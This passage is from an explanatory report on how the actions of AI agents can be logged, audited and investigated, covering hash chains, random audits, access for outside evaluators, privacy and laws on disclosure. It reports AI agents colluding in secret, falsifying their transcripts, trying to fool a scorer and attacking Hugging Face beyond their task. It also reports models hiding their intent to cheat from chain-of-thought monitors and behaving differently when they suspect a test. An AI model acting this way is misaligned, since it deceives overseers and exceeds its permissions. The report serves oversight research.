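| California SB 53 | Incident reports and published safety information from frontier developers | Binding and in force |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | Similar duties for frontier developers | Enacted, with duties starting from January 2027 |
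| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Limits on agents, approval points and accountable people | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Processes for managing AI risk within an organisation | Voluntary, unless a contract or another law requires them |
| OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI | Common names for recorded model and tool calls | Voluntary |

The general management standards don't solve the refund problem either. Janssen notes that NIST's framework does not specify what a record of an agent's actions should contain. An auditor can certify under ISO/IEC 42001 that a company manages its AI properly without establishing that its logs contain enough to answer a particular legal question. The conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, make it easier to combine logs from different software, but using the same name for a payment event doesn't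 show who authorised the payment.

Official harmonised standards in Europe are voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A detailed standard on logging could therefore specify much of what Article 12 leaves open, and would probably affect the design of agents well beyond the high-risk class.

### What is publicly documented

Without a duty to keep detailed records, companies decide what to log and what to tell their customers about it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents on agents, rather than a sample of products, to see what an outsider could learn. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each function, they recorded whether the document described it clearly, partly or not at all.

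| Clearly described | Research papers (46) | Other sources (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or traces | 28 | 9 |
| Checks placed before consequential actions | 5 | 1 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 3 | 1 |
| Ways to undo or repair an action | 2 | 0 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 0 | 1 |

The research papers are weak evidence here, because a paper that introduces a benchmark has little reason to describe an appeals process. The other sources are more relevant and follow much the same pattern, but there are only 17 of them. Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed technical documents, and one person did the main coding. Their standard was also strict, and another 40 of the 63 documents described checkpoints only in part, for example by mentioning human review without saying when it happens. The figures cover only what developers and researchers publish, and many of these documents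 may omit controls that exist.

The count for repairs is low partly because Shi and DiFranzo did not accept retries as repairs. That is reasonable for an agent that issues refunds, because if it has paid the wrong person, running the task again may send a second payment without recovering the first.

The former flatmate is in the weakest position of anyone in the refund case. She never dealt with the agent and can't see its transcript. To dispute the payment, she would need to know that an agent made it, have a reference number for that action and know whom to contact at the airline. Only one document in the sample clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

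## Whether the records can be trusted

If the airline gave the former flatmate the full transcript of the disputed refund, she would still have to decide whether to believe it. A record supports a conclusion only if it is complete, it is unaltered, the reasoning in it reflects why the agent acted, and the reader understands it. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 raised doubts about all four conditions.

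### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model powered roughly 95% of these agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both safety non-profits.

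Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool this scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. An AI analyst classified 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, though the investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

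OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

Their mistaken belief gave them a motive to alter their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed a clear interest in doing so, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. Goodhart's law applies to process records as it does to scores, because agents have a reason to manipulate whatever determines their mark. Expecting a reader did deter agents from simply handing in flags they had obtained improperly, but it also led them to do something much worse.

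The agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer but very rarely wrote about deceiving people. That is only mildly reassuring, because a human investigator would have read the same transcripts.

### Finding out what is missing

An investigator needs a second record to check whether the first is complete. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and had AI analysts search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The analysts found the action for 93 messages, identified only the likely agent for six, and could not trace the remaining one.

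The investigators concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but captured only a little over 90% of the activity itself. The second figure is based on a sample of 100 and could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Most transcripts were missing some of their agent's activity, partly because the software environment sometimes reset and erased it. They also didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

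This test can't find agents that never posted on the main board. Agents also used other channels, although the investigators' searches suggested that these carried only a small share of the traffic.

OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left a much larger gap. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later calculated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by one simple search for use of the message board. The investigators discovered only on that visit, while following up an earlier search for deception, that some agents had succeeded in falsifying entries. They then searched all the transcripts for tampering. A company can leave out most of what happened even if it selects transcripts in good faith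 and all of them are genuine.

The airline could run a similar check by comparing its agent's transcripts with the bank's list of payments. A payment that appears in no transcript would show that the transcripts are incomplete. If the agent wrongly refused a refund, the bank would have no record of it, so the airline would also need to check passengers' complaints against the transcripts.

### Later edits and false entries

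In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, the agent had falsified entries, so that the command or result shown did not match what had happened. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. Many agents also tried to change entries already recorded, but the investigators found none that succeeded.

The true number of falsified transcripts is probably higher, because the search missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence. More skilful falsification would also be harder to spot. The investigators argue that if agents had gone much further, they should have found some cases of intermediate severity. That is reasonable for the week they studied, but by 19 July agents had gained far more control over OpenAI's systems, and the investigators had no transcripts from that period.

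OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is compatible with the 7% figure only if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

A standard protection against later edits is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string of fixed length. A tiny change to the text produces a completely different string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same one. Each log entry, eᵢ, then gets a value calculated from that entry and the value before it:

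hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

In the three-entry log of the disputed refund, h₁ depends on the first entry, h₂ on the first two and h₃ on all three. If someone changes the €280 payment in the last entry to €28, the log no longer produces the original h₃. Changing the first entry changes all three values.

Anyone who controls the whole log could edit an entry and recalculate the values, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest one. The airline might send it to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor could then detect a change to any entry logged before the last transmission, without storing the passengers' data. Entries logged since then could still be changed without detection.

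A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, such as a transcript of a command that never ran. It also can't detect an action that nobody recorded, because the hashes are computed only from recorded entries. In OpenAI's case, a chain would have protected against the later edits that the investigators looked for and didn't find, but it would not have exposed any of the 96 falsified transcripts.

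OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had changed old messages but can't rule it out. If an outside party had held a chain value from 13 July, anyone could have checked whether the messages up to that date had been changed. For that, OpenAI would have had to keep a chained log of a channel it had never meant to exist.

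Catching false and missing entries requires a second recorder that the agent can't reach. If the two records disagree, at least one is wrong. The bank's record of a payment provides this check for the refund agent, and a separate log of network traffic could provide it for an agent that writes software. In October 2026 METR urged companies to treat the tools that observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. That seems right, given that agents have shown an interest in falsifying what those tools record.

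Someone also has to run the checks. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents on the board began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys for verifying their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without verifying the signature. An auditor who files the airline's hash values but never compares them with the log provides no more protection than an unverified signature does.

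### Written reasoning and real reasons

Even in a complete and unaltered transcript, the chain of thought may not give the real reason for an action. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, then examined the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

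Those models are old, and following a hint takes very little reasoning. Complicated plans are harder to keep out of the text. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the most capable model at each company it studied can't do long serial reasoning without its chain of thought. A plan in which each step depends on the last should therefore leave traces there, though a simple bias may leave none.

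The July incident fits this pattern. OpenAI found that the models reasoned very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents planning to disguise their chains of thought and found none, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen the reasoning as well as the actions. They don't know why the agents didn't try to hide their reasoning. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents had never learned to hide them.

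An explicit plan to cheat, written in an agent's chain of thought, is strong evidence that the agent intended to cheat. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of good faith. The investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people, but they caution that their searches could have missed stronger examples.

Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI penalised a model during training when a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. On an impossible task, for example, honest work earns nothing. If cheating earns one point and writing down the plan to cheat loses one point, cheating openly also earns nothing, while cheating without mentioning it earns one point.

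Since the incident, OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. It is also adding reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. If these score the written reasoning as well as the actions, they could teach models to hide the misbehaviour that monitoring is meant to detect. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping some monitors out of training, so that models aren't rewarded for satisfying them.

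### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently because it thinks it is in a test. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without acting on it, and one that behaves well either way would be harmless. But testers can't easily tell whether good behaviour in a test would continue outside it.

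Suppose the refund agent suspects a test in 96% of 500 test runs and always checks identities in those. In the other 20 runs, it skips the check 10% of the time. The airline would expect to see two skipped checks, a rate of 0.4%. If the agent never suspects a test in live work, the rate there will be 10%, or 25 times as high. The test transcripts could be complete, unaltered and accurate about the agent's reasons, and still lead the airline to underestimate how often the agent skips checks in live work. The airline would also have to check a sample of live refunds.

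Agents that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better either. The agents at OpenAI knew that they were working on a benchmark, and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but hundreds of them attacked it anyway.

### AI analysts and human readers

Many of the transcripts from July ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each one and about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages themselves.

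The analysis used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the total also covers repeated searches and work on the message board. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

Wijk and colleagues caught several errors. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it made a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed falsified entries that only the follow-up revealed. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

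The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied. Wijk called the analysts "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first had overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because other agents had approved it.

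GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Future investigators could hide transcripts with known falsifications among the real ones and count how many the analysts report. They could also give the same material to a model from another developer. These precautions wouldn't rule out a careful deception, but they would help investigators judge how far to trust the analysis.

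People misread evidence too. Until their third visit, the investigators thought the name of an important coordinating agent referred to a phase of a project. OpenAI's staff made a more serious mistake. On 27 June, a security alert led them to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not see the board's significance. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

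OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and in June it let the run continue despite an alert. Under its new rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Outside testers have also found gaps in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, according to METR and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

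### Who set the terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers no longer had access to it either.

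OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought in the published version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators were allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text mentioning it, and they said it had not.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told reporters that the investigation covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considers the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the causes. His criticism is somewhat more credible because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the investigators. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation,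 said that outside experts get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though those industries also protect their intellectual property.

The investigators defend the exercise as an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still going on, let them question nine researchers in some depth, and raised their model usage limits tenfold. It also invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Cotra said their view of the incident changed substantially over the six days. Without the two return visits, the public would probably not have learned about the falsified transcripts from this investigation.

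Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Nothing in the published evidence suggests that those conclusions are wrong. Readers still have to trust that OpenAI's terms kept nothing important out of view, especially about the period after 13 July.

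In November 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which employees they may interview. Those terms could affect the findings even if every record the assessors see is genuine.

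## Access, privacy, cost and the power to enforce

OpenAI could set those terms because the outside researchers had no legal right to its records. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that access for groups such as METR still depends on company policy. A company may have good reasons to refuse, since transcripts contain trade secrets and other people's personal data, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is also hiding something.

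### Trade secrets and gated access

Developers have particular reason to guard raw chains of thought, because a rival could use them for distillation. Transcripts from training runs can reveal how a developer designs its tasks and rewards. Transcripts of hacking tests may contain attacks that still work, so publishing everything would be a bad idea even if no company objected.

The usual compromise is gated access, in which a few outsiders see confidential material under an agreement. Anthropic is creating three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Assessors on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Middle-tier assessors get more information and may publish without permission. Only METR is on the top tier so far. Six of its researchers have company laptops,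 office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

The older terms were much worse. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. Even a rarely used veto can distort the public record, because readers may never learn of the reviews a company blocked. METR's Frontier Risk Report had a similar weakness. None of the four companies could veto the report, but any of them could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its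 information.

Redaction can also leave readers with a conclusion but not the evidence for it. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones. Later that month, OpenAI published richer data on the same subject and found only a small increase on a similar metric. OpenAI evidently considered the risk of publishing acceptable, which weakens the commercial argument for redaction, though the two companies' data may not be equally revealing.

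OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive than Anthropic's top tier. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal alignment tests. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. TheZvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. TheZvi welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

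A company can also keep the records in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where an assessor can search the data but not take it away. Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing organisation AVERI, calls this a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An enclave reduces the risk that secrets leak through the assessor. METR lets its researchers open only the transcripts of models they have clearance for (METR, 2026), but its *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An enclave doesn't prove that the company put all the relevant records into it.

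Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. A bank's auditor checks the accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. So an auditor who reaches a verdict from secret evidence is asking the public to trust one more opinion. METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about such risks. Cotra's argument is strong for claims about a model's motives but weaker for narrow questions that a record can settle, such as whether the refund agent exceeded its limit, because a competent outsider can check those in private.

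### What an investigator needs besides transcripts

In July 2026 METR described the access that independent researchers would need after a serious incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says they should get complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events, and be able to interview staff. They should also be able to run every model involved, to see whether it misbehaves again in similar situations, and to use an AI classifier to search the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

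An inquiry at Anthropic shows why being able to run the model matters. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that it believed this. Its researchers later edited the evidence the model had seen and restarted it from points in the transcript. The model still attacked when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it wrote. Someone with only the transcript could have suspected this, but testing it required running the model.

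Broader access doesn't guarantee an answer. Anthropic also searched its training data and found no single root cause. Apollo Research (2026) argues that assessors need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal workings, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. White-box access brings assessors closer to what a developer most wants to protect.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. Its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

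### Personal data

The refund agent's transcripts contain names, bank details and anything else passengers mentioned, such as an illness that made them miss a flight. They may also show how quickly each clerk approves payments, so a manager could use logs meant for supervising the agent to monitor the staff. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, call this a paradox, because the logging that makes an agent accountable can become surveillance.

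European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. These limits conflict with the needs of investigators, who want more records kept for longer because nobody knows in advance which transcript will matter.

A court can also override a company's deletion policy. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023 and sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those deleted by users, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but in November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI said more than 99.99%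 of them were irrelevant to the case. A second judge upheld the November order in January 2026.

Both sides had a point. Without the logs, the newspaper would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own product. But the order affected millions of people who had no part in the dispute, and a conversation that describes someone's job, town and illness can sometimes identify them even after names are removed.

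Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered records, selective disclosure and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. The airline might keep a bare event log, with code numbers in place of names, for several years. It could delete most full transcripts after six months but keep those linked to a complaint. If the former flatmate asks about the disputed refund, the airline could show her each step and the rule the agent followed, while hiding the other man's bank account.

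Deleting a transcript need not break the hash chain that protects the log. Instead of chaining the entries themselves, the software can chain a hash of each entry, eᵢ, combined with a random number, rᵢ:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(eᵢ, rᵢ))

The airline can then delete the entry and its random number but keep the inner hash, and an auditor can still verify the rest of the chain. If the hash had been made without a random number, someone could work out a deleted bank account number by hashing possible numbers until one matched. But the airline can't recover a deleted transcript if the complaint arrives in the seventh month.

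### What a random audit can find

People can't read every transcript, but a random sample answers some questions cheaply. If a share p of an agent's runs break a rule, an auditor who reads n runs chosen at random finds at least one breach with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one run in 1,000 breaks the rule, a reader who recognises every breach has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one in a random sample of 3,000 transcripts. If the reader misses one breach in five, the chance falls to 91%. At $5 per transcript, reading the sample costs $15,000, compared with $5 million for reading a million transcripts.

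The same sample is much less likely to include rarer breaches. The chance of finding one is 26% if they occur once in 10,000 runs and 3% if they occur once in 100,000.

An audit also fails if the audited firm has even slight control over the sample. Suppose 1,000 of the airline's million runs broke the rule, and its staff leave 900 of those off the list they give the auditor. The auditor still gets more than 99.9% of the runs, but the chance that a random sample of 3,000 includes a breach drops from 95% to 26%. The auditor can best prevent this by taking a list that the firm can no longer edit, checking it against a second record such as the bank's payments, and then drawing the sample from it.

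Auditors can save work by concentrating on risky runs. If the airline's 50,000 largest payments contain 800 of the 1,000 breaches, checking 186 random runs from that group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. However, the auditor then learns nothing about the other 950,000 runs.

Rare and serious events call for a search of every transcript. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of its four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Staff noticed the omission only when they assembled files for METR. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. The review found nothing else as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random sample of 3,000 of the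 481 million transcripts would have had about one chance in 23,000 of including any of them.

A developer can use its own models and computers for such a search, but few outsiders could pay for it. The Hugging Face investigation used about $300 of model time per transcript. At that rate, searching 9.2 million transcripts would cost nearly $2.8 billion, though many are presumably shorter. Qualified people are scarce too. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

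### Agents that no single company can account for

An auditor needs to know who holds the records of an agent's runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run an agent on a private computer and log nothing, and the model's developer never sees the runs. Regulators can barely enforce a duty to keep logs against users they don't know about.

The systems the agent interacts with may still have records. Hugging Face's forensic analysis of the July attack identified about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Banks, cloud hosts and websites could keep similar logs and require an agent identifier before they allow risky actions. Their logs would show what an agent did to them but not its reasoning, and an attacker could supply a false identifier.

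Ordinary commercial agents raise a different problem, because several companies may each hold part of the record. An airline refund could involve the passenger's own agent, the airline's scaffold, a developer's model and an outside identity check. If each of the four firms independently has a 90% chance of keeping a usable record, an investigator has only a 66% chance of getting all four records.

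Jenkins and colleagues point out that a supervisor may see only the final output while another company controls the log of the step that went wrong. They want researchers to work out which decisions each firm in a chain controls, what evidence would show its contribution to an incident, and when its duties pass to another firm. The airline can require log-sharing in its contracts, but a small airline has little leverage over a large vendor.

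Some of those firms will be abroad. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use in the EU. Article 54 also requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative must keep technical documentation and supply it on request. That gives regulators someone to contact, but the documentation describes how a model works and doesn't include transcripts of individual refunds. A company with no assets in Europe may also ignore a fine.

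### Powers to compel disclosure

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

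Using these powers takes staff and expertise. Gardhouse and colleagues describe enforcement divided between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, and argue that governments struggle to provide the technical skill and money needed to govern agents. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot models evading human oversight. METR is helping a regulator while relying on the regulated companies for access. Such overlap is hard to avoid because there are so few qualified assessors.

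The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, so senators have had to request information by letter. In September 2026 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) requested a list of all incidents where OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, according to IAPP. A company can decline to answer such letters unless a committee issues a subpoena. Six companies also signed a commitment at the White House that month, but it is voluntary and non-binding, as Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* complains.

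State law goes somewhat further. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Illinois passed the first American law requiring third-party safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. Large developers will have to commission the audits themselves and publish summaries. A compliance audit can show whether a company followed its own safety framework, but not necessarily whether the framework is adequate.

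Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three federal proposals that were pending in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | Who examines the developer or its models | What else it provides | Status in December 2026 |
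|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restrictions on models | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor commissioned by the developer | Published audit summaries | Audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | A new federal regulator | No binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | A new federal regulator | Approval before an advanced model's release | Proposed |
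| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on capability growth | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, the comparison Anthropic uses for METR's access. A bank can't withdraw its examiners' access when it dislikes their findings. Government evaluators with a legal right to be in the building could see records before the company had selected or redacted them.

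They might still grow close to the people they examine. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of METR's November report while the project was under way. The researcher declined, and METR's updated policy would now require recusal. The draft is also slow, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the time horizon METR measures keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time.

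### Why a compute threshold is easier to enforce

A compute threshold avoids most of these difficulties, since a regulator can roughly check a developer's total compute from outside. The regulator doesn't have to read transcripts, protect passengers' data or put staff in the developer's offices.

To prove that the refund agent broke a rule, an authority would have to get the log, show that it is complete and establish which rule and payment limit applied that night. The airline could contest every step. If a proven breach costs €10 million and a missing log costs €1 million, a company that expects the log to prove a breach also has a financial reason to get rid of it.

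One remedy is to hold missing evidence against the company that should have produced it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for products sold from 9 December 2026, and Jenkins and colleagues note that it can treat software as a product. If a company fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But the directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it wouldn't help the former flatmate recover her €280.

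Writing a number into a law doesn't always make the law easy to enforce. Anthropic's draft federal bill defines the mass casualties that could justify halting a model as at least 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A count of chips can't establish such a risk, so the government would need test transcripts, incident reports and experts who could tell a judge what the model was likely to do next.
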